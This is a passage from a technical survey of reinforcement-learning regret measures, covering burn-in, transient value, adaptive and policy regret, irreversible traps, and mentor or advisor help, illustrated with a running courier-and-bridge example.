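A theorem that gives only a growth rate for regret doesn't specify a horizon T. If the rate is sublinear, regret per step approaches zero as T grows, but this can take many steps. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that wastes its first million steps and then acts perfectly has sublinear regret, because its total regret never exceeds a million.

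*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) gives an algorithm for episodic problems whose regret grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the total number of steps T is large. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its regret grows like √(HSAT), so regret per step shrinks like √(HSA/T).

In a small problem with H = 10, S = 20 and A = 4, such as moving in four directions on a board of 20 squares, HSA is 800. The rate falls below 0.01 per step only after 8 million steps, or 800,000 episodes. Reaching 0.001 takes 800 million steps.

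These figures ignore constants, logarithms and the bound's other terms, one of which, H²S²A, adds 160,000 in the example. With all the terms included, but still without constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 0.01 per step after about 40 million steps. With the constants and logarithms that Azar and colleagues prove, the H²S²A term alone exceeds 200 billion at 8 million steps. An agent cannot lose more than 8 million in that many steps, and the theorem gives no information until after more than 500 billion steps.

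Later papers have reduced this "burn-in", the time before a bound reaches its optimal form. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) eliminates it, up to logarithmic factors, for problems whose transition probabilities may differ between steps of an episode. The best possible rate for such problems is √(H³SAK) over K episodes, which equals √(H²SAT), so the example now needs 80 million steps to reach 0.01. The paper's bound multiplies this rate by the square root of the fifth power of a logarithm, which is about 3,300 at 80 million steps and 95% confidence.

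In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) gave the first algorithm whose regret bound has no logarithms in its main term. The bound still has a remainder proportional to H³S²A(log K)². In the example, ignoring constants, the remainder is larger than the main term until about 30 trillion episodes.

These are upper bounds, and algorithms often do much better in practice. But there is also a lower bound for problems of this kind: every algorithm has some environment in which its regret is at least of order √(H³SAK), or of order HK if K is below HSA. HK is the most reward anyone could earn in K episodes. In the example, no algorithm can guarantee that it will not lose a fixed fraction of the available reward over the first few hundred episodes. A claim of low regret that early must be based on a narrower set of environments or on measured performance.

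### Optimal in the long run, but falling further behind

Over an infinite horizon, the conflict between low regret and guaranteed outcomes can disappear. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study an agent that tries to maximize its long-run average reward per step. At the start, an adversary picks one model from a set of possible models and must keep it. Each model gives the probabilities of moving between states. Most earlier work simplifies the calculation by letting the adversary choose the worst probabilities separately for each state, or by imposing a similar structure. Wang and Si also allow the uncertainty in different states to be linked, as when one unknown trait of a patient affects every stage of a disease.

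Let $\alpha_p$ be the best long-run average reward in model p, and let $\alpha^*$ be the lowest of these averages across the set of models. No policy can guarantee more than $\alpha^*$, because no policy earns more than that in the worst model. A policy with sublinear regret in every model earns a long-run average of $\alpha_p$ in each, which is never below $\alpha^*$, so it achieves the best possible guarantee. The argument requires that such a policy exist, which Wang and Si ensure by assuming, roughly, that the agent can recover from any mistake.

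For the courier, $\alpha^*$ is 8. Over 100 days, C guarantees only 792, compared with 800 for B. C's total remains 8 lower over longer horizons, but the difference per day shrinks toward zero, so in the long run both guarantee an average of 8 a day.

For other policies, the total loss keeps growing. Suppose a courier tries the bridge on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and keeps using it once it works. In E2, each attempt loses 8, which adds up to 80 by day 100, 800 by day 10,000 and 8,000 by day 1,000,000. The average loss per day tends to zero, so the policy is still optimal in the long run, but the courier keeps falling further behind B.

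Wang and Si measure this with what they call the transient value:

$$\text{TV}(\pi) = \inf_{p}\, \liminf_{T\to\infty}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t - \alpha^*)\right]$$

The transient value is the total by which the policy ends up ahead of or behind the best guaranteed average, in the model where it does worst. It is 0 for B, −8 for C and minus infinity for the courier who keeps trying the bridge. Wang and Si prove that the transient value has a finite upper limit but can be arbitrarily low, even for a policy that is optimal in the long run. Their example has one state and two actions, which pay 0 and 1. A policy takes the action that pays 0 in bursts that get longer but much rarer, so its average tends to 1 while its total shortfall grows without bound.

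In the worst model, the shortfall equals the regret, so a policy whose regret grows like √T falls behind by at most order √T. Wang and Si say that learning algorithms typically fall behind without limit because they must keep exploring. C avoids this only because the courier learns everything about the bridge from a single trip.

### Testing whether the model still fits

Wang and Si propose a policy that assumes the worst model, p\*, until the evidence contradicts it. The policy works in stages of 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, and does the following in stage j:

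1. It follows the best policy for p\*.
2. After each step, it computes how much better a mixture of other models explains the transitions observed since the stage began:

$$\Lambda_n = \int \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \frac{Q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}{P_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}\, \Pi(dQ)$$

3. If Λ reaches $1/\rho_j$, it switches to an ordinary learning algorithm for the rest of the stage.

Here $P_0$ gives the transition probabilities under p\* and its best policy, Q is an alternative set of probabilities, and Π weights the alternatives. The threshold uses $\rho_j = 2^{-\zeta j}$, where the designer chooses $\zeta > 1$.

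If p\* is the true model, Λ behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are at best fair. Such a gambler has a chance of at most ρ of ever reaching 1/ρ. A false alarm in stage j therefore has a probability of at most $2^{-\zeta j}$, and it loses at most $2^j$, the length of the stage, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ζ = 2, the expected losses from the stages are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. The full bound is

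$$\text{TV} \;\ge\; -\frac{2^{\zeta}}{2^{\zeta}-1}\,|v^*| \;-\; \frac{1}{2^{\zeta-1}-1}$$

where |v\*| is the largest difference that the starting state can make to the total reward when the agent follows the best policy for p\* in that model.

If p\* is false and the transitions show this, the expected time to reject it in stage j is proportional to log(1/ρ), and so to j. Over all the stages, these delays total order (log T)². The extra reward available in a more favourable model grows in proportion to T, so it eventually outweighs the delays.

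In the worst model, this bound on the shortfall holds at every $T$. In a more favorable model, the proof shows only that the agent eventually gets ahead of $\alpha^*$. Until then it may be behind, possibly for a long time if the model closely resembles $p^*$.

The test also depends on what the agent's current policy lets it observe. In the courier's problem, the worst model is E2, where the best policy is always to take the road. The road yields 8 whether or not the bridge is open, so the courier never sees evidence against E2 and never tries the bridge. The courier therefore follows policy B, which has a transient value of 0 and a regret of 2T in E1. If the road were visibly quieter when the bridge is open, the test could reject E2.

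Wang and Si's theorem holds if every other model produces different transitions in the states that the agent keeps visiting, and this condition excludes this problem. The theorem also holds if the agent keeps visiting every state, but then the agent can have a bounded shortfall against the guarantee and still have linear regret.

### Regret on every interval and against a changing comparator

Total regret over the whole horizon can be low despite a long bad stretch. Online learning usually measures regret against the best single action, which in E3 is the road. B therefore has zero regret by this standard, even though it ignored a better route for the first 50 days. Martin and colleagues also point out that a fixed comparator may itself do badly, in which case low regret against it is little evidence that the learner did well.

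**Adaptive regret** is the largest regret on any interval within the horizon, measured against the best single action for that interval. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) credits the definition to Hazan and Seshadhri (2007). **Dynamic regret** compares the agent with the best action at each step, which can change every day. Murphy also calls dynamic regret "adaptive regret", so that term is ambiguous. The table gives all three measures in E3.

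| Policy | Regret against the best single route | Adaptive regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: always the road | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C: the bridge until it fails to pay, then the road | −92 | 8 | 8 |
| D: the bridge once, then commit | 300 | 400 | 400 |

C's regret against the best single route is negative because C changes routes and earns 92 more than it would by always taking the road, the better single route. Adaptive and dynamic regret are equal here because the bridge changes only once. If the bridge opened every other day, B's adaptive regret would be 2, because the bridge beats the road only on intervals of a single day. B's dynamic regret would be 100, because B would miss 2 on each of the 50 open days.

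An agent with low adaptive regret does well on any interval an evaluator picks, provided the regret is low relative to the interval's length. *Online Learning* (2019) explains that worst-case adaptive regret over T steps grows at least as fast as √T, which makes it meaningless for intervals of about √T steps or fewer. For example, over 10,000 steps with payoffs between 0 and 1, a regret bound of 100 allows an agent to earn nothing on an interval of 100 steps.

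*Strongly* adaptive regret fixes this by requiring a bound that shrinks with the interval. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) shows how to turn an ordinary low-regret learner into one that meets this requirement. The method runs copies of the learner on intervals of different lengths and combines their choices. Later work reduced the regret on an interval of τ steps to about √(τ log T), or roughly 30 for the interval of 100 steps. The drawbacks are an extra logarithmic factor and the computation needed to run many copies.

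Low dynamic regret is sometimes impossible. Suppose an adversary fixes the bridge's calendar in advance by tossing a coin for each day. The courier cannot expect to earn more than 8 a day, while the best route each day earns an average of 9, so expected dynamic regret grows by at least 1 a day. Theorems about dynamic regret therefore assume a "variation budget", a limit on the sum of the environment's changes from one step to the next.

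Even a small budget W makes learning slower. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a lower bound on regret proportional to $W^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ by dividing the horizon into blocks of h steps and giving the agent a new problem in each. The options in a block differ by about 1/√h, which is too little to detect reliably within h steps, so the agent loses about √h per block and T/√h in total. Each new problem uses about 1/√h of the budget, so the shortest blocks the budget allows are about $(T/W)^{2/3}$ steps long. Substituting this for h gives the bound. With a budget of 1 and a million steps, the bound is about 10,000, ignoring constants, compared with about 1,000 for the √T rate in an unchanging environment.

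*Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds the same powers for episodic problems, with the number of episodes in place of T. Restarting a learning algorithm at intervals can help it cope with change by discarding outdated data. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) uses restarts to achieve sublinear dynamic regret, and gives a version that learns a suitable restart schedule when the variation budget is unknown.

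Checking for change also loses reward when nothing changes, as it did for the courier who retried the bridge every tenth day. Suppose the bridge is closed and the courier tries it every n days. If it never opens, the failed attempts lose about 8T/n in reward over T days. If it opens permanently just after a failed attempt, the courier misses about 2n in reward before finding out. Over 100 days, trying every 20 days makes both losses about 40.

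This conflict does not depend on noise, since one trip reveals the state of the bridge exactly. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, analyzes it for problems with A options, at most one of which improves. A policy designed for the right amount of change can do well, but no single policy can do as well for every amount of change. For some amount, any single policy's regret must exceed that of the policy designed for it by a factor of order $(T/A)^{1/4}$, where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 8 for two options and 10,000 steps.

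## Mistakes that cannot be undone and the choice of comparison

A courier who checks whether a closed bridge has reopened loses a day's pay if it is still closed. If a failed check could also destroy the van, even one check might be too many, because good work on later days could not make up for the loss. A situation from which no later action can recover the lost value is called a trap.

The two views of regret disagree over traps, which are mistakes that cannot be undone, because most theorems that guarantee low regret exclude them, either by assumption or by resetting the environment after each episode. Critics conclude that the guarantees hold only where mistakes matter least. Defenders answer that no agent can do well by any measure if its first guess may be fatal and it has nothing to base that guess on.

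### Heaven or hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why learning agents need some further assumption. On the first step, the agent goes left or right. One side leads to heaven, which gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to hell, which gives 0. The agent can never leave either one. Heaven is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other, and the agent has no information about which environment it is in.

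Suppose a policy goes left with probability p. Over T steps the optimal policy earns T − 1 in either environment, so the policy's regret is

$$(1-p)(T-1) \;\text{ if heaven is on the left}, \qquad p\,(T-1) \;\text{ if heaven is on the right}$$

The two regrets add up to T − 1, so the larger is at least (T − 1)/2. Every policy, randomized or not, therefore has linear regret in at least one of the environments. The agent learns which environment it is in by the second step, but by then it can no longer use the information.

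*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which the agent starts in the good state and stays there as long as it takes the right action. One wrong action moves it permanently to a state with zero reward. The second environment swaps the two actions, and the agent faces the same dilemma on its first step.

Linear regret does not always mean that an agent is fragile, though. Suppose the agent can also wait, which pays 0.9 a step and leaves both doors available. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that always waits earns 900, against 999 for the optimal policy, so its regret is 99 and grows by 0.1 a step. An agent that tosses a coin on the first step has an expected regret of about 500. Waiting is clearly more robust, but neither it nor any other policy can achieve sublinear regret here. Worst-case regret at T = 1,000 does rank the two policies sensibly, so the mistake is to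 judge robustness by the growth rate alone.

### Environments that forgive

To prove that an agent can learn, researchers have looked for the weakest assumption that excludes traps. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) calls an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still reach the best possible long-run average reward. An environment can be recoverable even if the agent can never return to an earlier state.

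For any countable class of recoverable environments, Ryabko and Hutter prove that some policy's average reward gets arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but it may keep falling away again. To make the average settle at the best level, they also require recovery to be fast. Someone who takes k bad actions and then learns the true environment must be able to keep up from then on with someone who acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k.

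For environments where mistakes cannot be undone, they define a worst-case optimal value, which is the best long-run average reward an agent can still achieve after the worst possible history. In the heaven-or-hell environment this value is 0, so an agent in hell has already achieved it.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, state recoverability for agents that discount future rewards:

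$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\!\left[V^*(h_t)\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[V^*(h_t)\right]\right| \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before step t, and $V^*(h_t)$ is the best discounted value still available after it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first expectation assumes that the agent has followed the optimal policy π\* so far, and the second that it has followed some other policy π. The condition requires the difference between them to tend to zero as t grows, so that an agent that switches to the optimal policy at a late step can still get nearly as much value from then on as one that followed it from the start, however badly it acted before. In the heaven-or-hell example, the difference stays at 1 forever.

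Leike and colleagues study Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a probability for each environment in a countable list. The agent draws one environment at random according to these probabilities, follows the best policy for it for a while, updates the probabilities and draws again. If the true environment is on the list, they prove two results:

- With or without recoverability, the expected gap between the best discounted value available from the present situation and the value of the agent's own policy tends to zero. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean.
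- If the environment is recoverable and the discounting is well behaved, regret is also sublinear.

Neither result gives a rate.

Discounting can make an agent short-sighted. Suppose an agent can choose a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or a reward of 0.1 on every step. If it discounts each further step by a factor of 0.8, the second option is worth only 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so it takes the first. Its undiscounted regret over 1,000 steps is 99 and grows with the horizon, even though it knew everything about the environment and followed the best policy for its discounted reward. Leike and colleagues point out that this can happen only if the environment is not recoverable.

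Asymptotic optimality is a weak guarantee because an agent can satisfy it even after a mistake it cannot undo. In the heaven-or-hell example, an agent that has gone to hell has no better action available, so the gap between its value and the optimal value is zero from the second step on. The agent is therefore asymptotically optimal, even though its regret is T − 1. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this standard gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, and that it even requires the agent to explore every trap in case one leads to high reward.

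One of their examples shows how much reward such thoroughness can lose even when there is no trap. A slot machine has one arm that always pays 0.99 and 100 other arms, of which one always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.98 and thinks each of the 100 arms is equally likely to be the good one does best to stay with the 0.99. It loses only 1 over 100 steps, but never becomes asymptotically optimal. Thompson sampling does, after pulling about 50 worthless arms on average. If pulling a worthless arm also broke the machine, the first agent would do just as well, while Thompson sampling would almost certainly end up with nothing.

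Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality either. An agent that pulls the worse of two arms on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better arm on all other steps, has logarithmic regret but never stops making bad choices.

### A bridge that takes the van with it

The courier's third environment, E3, had a bridge that closed on day 51. In a new environment, E5, the bridge again pays 10 a day for 50 days, but if the courier takes it on day 51, it collapses and destroys the van. Without a van, the courier earns nothing on any route.

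The best policy takes the bridge for 50 days and the road for 50, earning 900. Policy C, which takes the bridge until the bridge fails to pay, earns 500 and then loses the van, so its regret is 400. Policy B, which always takes the road, earns 800, so its regret is 100. In E3, C made the same decision on day 51, but its regret was only 8 because it could switch to the road the next morning.

Now suppose an evaluator looks at each day separately and asks only how much more the courier could have been paid that day. On day 51 the road would have paid 8. From day 52 on, no choice pays anything, so C makes no further mistakes. The total is 8, the same as in E3, because this method does not count the loss of the van.

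Kosoy describes a version of episodic regret that has this weakness. Nothing resets between episodes, and the comparator starts each one from the state left by the agent's earlier actions. The result for the courier depends on how long an episode is.

| Length of each episode | Regret of B in E5 | Regret of C in E5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 8 |
| 10 days | 100 | 80 |
| 25 days | 100 | 200 |
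| 50 days | 100 | 400 |
| 100 days | 100 | 400 |

With episodes of ten days or less, C looks better than B, because the loss of the van counts only in the episode where it happens. In every later episode, the comparison starts with the van already wrecked. Kosoy notes that a policy can therefore enter a trap and still have sublinear regret in this sense. He adds that algorithms built to achieve such regret over broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

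Regret against the optimal policy from day 1 does count the loss in full. It can even produce considerable caution. Suppose the courier knows only that the bridge may collapse on some day, and that it is open and safe until then. A deterministic policy that first takes the bridge on day j might meet the collapse that very day. It would then have earned 8(j − 1), while the best policy would have used the bridge until the day before and the road from then on. The regret is

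$$10(j-1) + 8(101-j) - 8(j-1) \;=\; 806 - 6j$$

which ranges from 800 for a first crossing on day 1 to 206 for one on day 100. B never takes the bridge, and its regret is at most 200, so minimax regret selects B over every other deterministic policy. The rule is thus quite capable of avoiding a disaster, as long as the disaster is on the list and the comparator is not made to share it.

### Policy regret

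Online learning usually has no explicit states, but the same problem arises when an environment reacts to what the agent does. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that standard regret then loses much of its meaning. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward on step t, which may depend on all the agent's actions so far. Against a fixed action y, the two measures are

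$$\text{standard:}\quad \max_y\, \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right]$$

$$\text{policy regret:}\quad \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y,\dots,y) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Standard regret compares the agent's performance with how it would have done by playing y if the environment had still reacted to its real actions. Policy regret compares it with how the agent would have done if it had played y all along and the environment had reacted to that. The two are equal if the environment ignores the agent's past actions.

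In E5, the better single route is the road, which earns 800. The table compares the measures, and its last row repeats the day-by-day evaluation.

| Comparison in E5 | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| With the optimal policy from day 1 | 100 | 400 |
| With the best single route from day 1 (policy regret) | 0 | 300 |
| With the best single route, given the agent's own past (standard regret) | 0 | 0 |
| With the best-paid route each day, given the agent's own past | 100 | 8 |

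C's standard regret is zero. Given C's own past, taking the road every day would have paid 8 on each of the first 51 days and nothing afterwards, because C had wrecked the van. That totals 408, less than the 500 C earned. Arora and colleagues observe that an algorithm could exploit this on purpose. If it finds an action that makes every option bad on the next round, it can keep its standard regret low by repeating that action, because the alternatives it is compared with also do badly.

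Policy regret prevents this, but no learner can guarantee that it will be sublinear. The proof uses an environment built around the learner's first action. Suppose that action is y with probability p. In the environment, starting with y leads to the worst reward on every later step, and starting with any other action leads to the best. As in the heaven-or-hell example, the learner's later actions make no difference, so its standard regret is zero while its policy regret is about pT.

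Guaranteeing sublinear policy regret requires a limit on how long an action can affect rewards. Suppose each reward depends only on the current action and the m before it. This excludes a wrecked van, which affects all later rewards. The learner can then repeat each chosen action for a block of steps and pass the average reward to an ordinary algorithm, as if the block were one step. Only the first m rewards in a block depend on actions from earlier blocks. With this change, an algorithm whose standard regret grows like √T has policy regret that grows like $T^{2/3}$, which is faster but still sublinear.

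Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low policy regret and low standard regret can be incompatible, so policy regret is not simply the stricter measure. In their example, repeating the same action gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Switching after two identical actions gives 1, but whenever the last two actions differ, the next step gives 0. The best plan is never to switch, which gives a total reward of about 50 over 100 steps and no policy regret. Its standard regret is also about 50, because on nearly every step a switch would have given 1 instead of 1/2. In this example, a plan can have low standard regret only if its total reward is very low.

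In the same paper, Arora and colleagues show that low standard regret implies low policy regret in a two-player game where both players use low-regret algorithms that respond only gradually to each other's recent moves. They also show that common algorithms, including the weighting method from online learning, are gradual enough. Judging an agent on its own history is therefore reasonable when the other side is a slowly adapting learner with its own interests, but unsafe when one action can change everything that follows.

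### The case for judging an agent on its own history

Some researchers would keep the agent's own history as the basis for comparison even when its actions have lasting effects. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) considers agents that never stop learning, in a world far more complex than any model they could store. Such an agent has no final policy to evaluate and cannot start again, so nobody can estimate what another policy would have earned from the beginning.

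They propose to treat every history as the start of a new world and ask how well the agent does in the worlds it actually enters. The comparison uses a "deviation" φ, a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with "always take the road". Deviation regret is

$$\rho(\varphi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i \,\Big|\, \varphi, h_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i \,\Big|\, h_t\Big]\right)$$

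At each step, the formula starts from the agent's real history $h_t$ and compares the discounted reward over the next stretch with and without the deviation. An agent is "hindsight rational" if, for every deviation in a chosen set, the average gain from deviating tends to zero or below. An agent that randomizes enough can estimate this gain from its own experience by giving more weight to the times it happened to act as the deviation would.

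Deviation regret looks ahead, so it is more demanding than a comparison of immediate rewards. With no discounting and a ten-day window, C's choice of the bridge on day 51 of E5 counts as a loss of 80 compared with the road. But the windows that begin in the first six weeks all favor the bridge. When the differences are summed over all starting days, C comes out 470 ahead of "always the road", although that policy would have earned 300 more than C. The days after the collapse add nothing to the sum, so the average tends to zero as the job gets longer, whatever the van was worth.

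Bowling and Elelimy discuss the objection that deviations would have changed which situations the agent met. They reply that deviation regret still has a clear meaning, because it measures how much the agent would have preferred the change in the situations it actually met. They accept that it cannot rank two agents, since each meets different situations, but recommend it for judging whether an agent is adapting effectively.

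Regret measured on an agent's own history is a sensible way to judge how well the agent adapts, since a courier who has lost the van may still be adapting as well as anyone could. As a measure of robustness, it leaves out the most important question, whether a better courier would still have the van. Agents can keep this kind of regret low in very general environments, but it overlooks traps, which are mistakes that cannot be undone. Policy regret does count traps, but no agent can keep it low without further assumptions.

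### Asking for help

People seldom learn about fatal mistakes by making them. They ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let an agent ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They define the reward on each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is then a product, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

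$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the situation on step t, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy, $a_t$ the agent's action and $\mu_t$ the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

A small risk on every step lowers a product much more than a sum. Suppose the agent takes a risk of 1/√T on each of T steps. Its shortfall in the sum is √T, which is sublinear and would be an excellent result in ordinary online learning. But over 10,000 steps the risk is 1% a step, and the chance of surviving all of them is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. The goal is therefore for total regret, not the average, to tend to zero as the horizon grows, and for the agent to need help on a shrinking share of the steps.

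The 2024 paper proves that, in general, if an agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret tends to 1. This means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk, and the agent cannot infer which action is safe in one section from what it knows about the others.

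Suppose an agent has a million steps, divided into 10,000 sections, and can ask 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and is wrong in about half of those. If the risk can change only as fast as the simplest version of the proof allows, no single mistake carries a risk above 1 in 20,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000.

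Two further assumptions make success possible. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning, which the class in the proof is not. And knowledge must transfer between similar situations, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x)\big) - \mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x')\big)\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

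If the mentor recommends an action in situation x′, taking it in situation x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′. The agent uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do, and occasionally asks for help at random to keep learning. It also asks whenever its current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. Total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help then both tend to zero.

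### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

An agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. The 2025 paper, which introduced heaven or hell, therefore extends the guarantee to total reward in environments with irreversible changes, no resets and infinitely many states. The proof passes through three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one kind of problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

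1. An ordinary learner sees the right answer after every step. If it sees the answer on only k randomly chosen steps out of T, it makes at most T/k times as many mistakes as its bound allows for k steps.
2. Adding the rule about unfamiliar situations limits the harm of each mistake to Lε, where ε is the distance at which the agent starts asking. With a suitable ε for each horizon, the total harm tends to zero as T grows.
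3. Any algorithm with this guarantee against catastrophe also has low regret in total reward, at most T + 1 times as large.

The last step works because the agent never observes the danger, so its guarantee holds for every definition of "catastrophe" that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that represent the chance of moving to different groups of states. An agent that does almost as well as the mentor on all of them must visit states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor.

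Their regret runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state, so it charges the agent for ending up somewhere worse. The proof splits it in two, where $s_t$ and $s^m_t$ are the states that the agent and the mentor reach:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)) - r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\right]}_{\text{regret from being in worse states}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t,a_t)\right]}_{\text{regret from worse actions}}$$

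In E5, a mentor who knows about the bridge earns 900. In the states that C reaches, the mentor's choices would earn 10 on each of the first 50 days, 8 on day 51 and nothing after that, for a total of 508. C's regret of 400 therefore consists of 392 from worse states and 8 from worse actions, and the day-by-day evaluation counted only the 8.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This growth is sublinear, but close to linear when n is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing average regret to 1% per step takes about 10⁸ steps with one dimension and 10⁴⁴ with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably.

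### Delegation to an advisor

Kosoy obtained a regret bound for environments with traps six years earlier, using a different method called delegative reinforcement learning. The agent can hand a decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it.

The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. As in Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If so, the agent takes the action, because a sane advisor would only take it if it were safe. Otherwise the agent delegates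 to the advisor. In the heaven or hell example, the agent delegates the first step and the advisor leads it to heaven.

| | Asking a mentor | Delegating to an advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | Infinitely many | Finitely many |
| What the agent has at the start | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a way to measure how similar situations are | A finite list of hypotheses, one of them true |
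| What the helper must do | Follow a fixed policy, good or bad | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action |
| What the agent's reward approaches | The mentor's | The optimal policy's |

The last row shows an important advantage of delegation. The advisor needs to be careful but can otherwise act almost at random, because the agent learns from the advisor only what is safe and works out for itself what is best. An agent that delegated every decision could have high regret.

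The number of delegations also grows slowly, as the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Regret as a share of the maximum falls at the same rate. At a horizon of 10⁸ steps, that means about 100 delegations and a regret of 1%, ignoring constants. But the constants are large. The regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so with 1,000 hypotheses, a regret of 1% requires a horizon of about 10²⁶ steps, even ignoring every other factor.

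### What the helper has to know

Asking for help partly addresses the critics' complaint about unforeseen scenarios. The agent doesn't need a list of dangers, and when it has a mentor, it doesn't need a model of the environment either. A hazard its designers never thought of is harmless if the agent notices that the situation is unfamiliar and the mentor knows what to do, but either condition can fail.

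On day 51 of E5, the courier sees a bridge that has held 50 times. If a situation consists only of how the bridge looks, and it looks the same as ever, the courier has no reason to ask. Local generalization rules this case out by assumption, because it requires that situations this close differ little in what is safe. Including the date in the situation would make day 51 new, but it would also make every other day new, and the courier would have to ask every morning. The courier needs a description that includes the crack in the bridge but not the date.

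Plaut and colleagues make a similar point with spots on X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good description must not treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same. The agent needs only the distance from its present situation to the nearest relevant earlier one, not the full description. But it has to measure that distance perfectly. They compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is a major open problem. They also assume the agent observes the whole state.

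Safety also depends on the mentor, because the guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor would also have driven onto the bridge, the agent has no regret when the bridge collapses under the van. The 2024 paper recommends that high-stakes applications have a mentor who is almost always safe, and says it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

Kosoy's sanity condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose that, until someone repairs the bridge's supports, there is some chance each day that they will give way and flood the depot. Any delay then risks a permanent loss, so an advisor who doesn't start the repair immediately is not sane. The condition is easy to meet where people know the traps and can avoid them with ordinary care, as in much of surgery or driving. It is hardest to meet where the danger is new to everyone, including the advisor.

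## Whether low regret forces an agent to model its environment

Low regret could also be evidence of robustness if agents can achieve it only by having a world model, which is information from which someone could predict the effects of actions on the environment. Low regret on familiar tasks would then show that an agent knows things that would also help with unfamiliar ones. This matters because an agent that meets a danger nobody can warn it about has only its own knowledge to rely on.

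People have long disagreed about whether good performance requires a model of the environment. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which many readers take to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way, which is also true of a controller that always does the same thing. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a model isn't necessary, because intelligent behavior can arise from direct interaction with the world without any internal representation.

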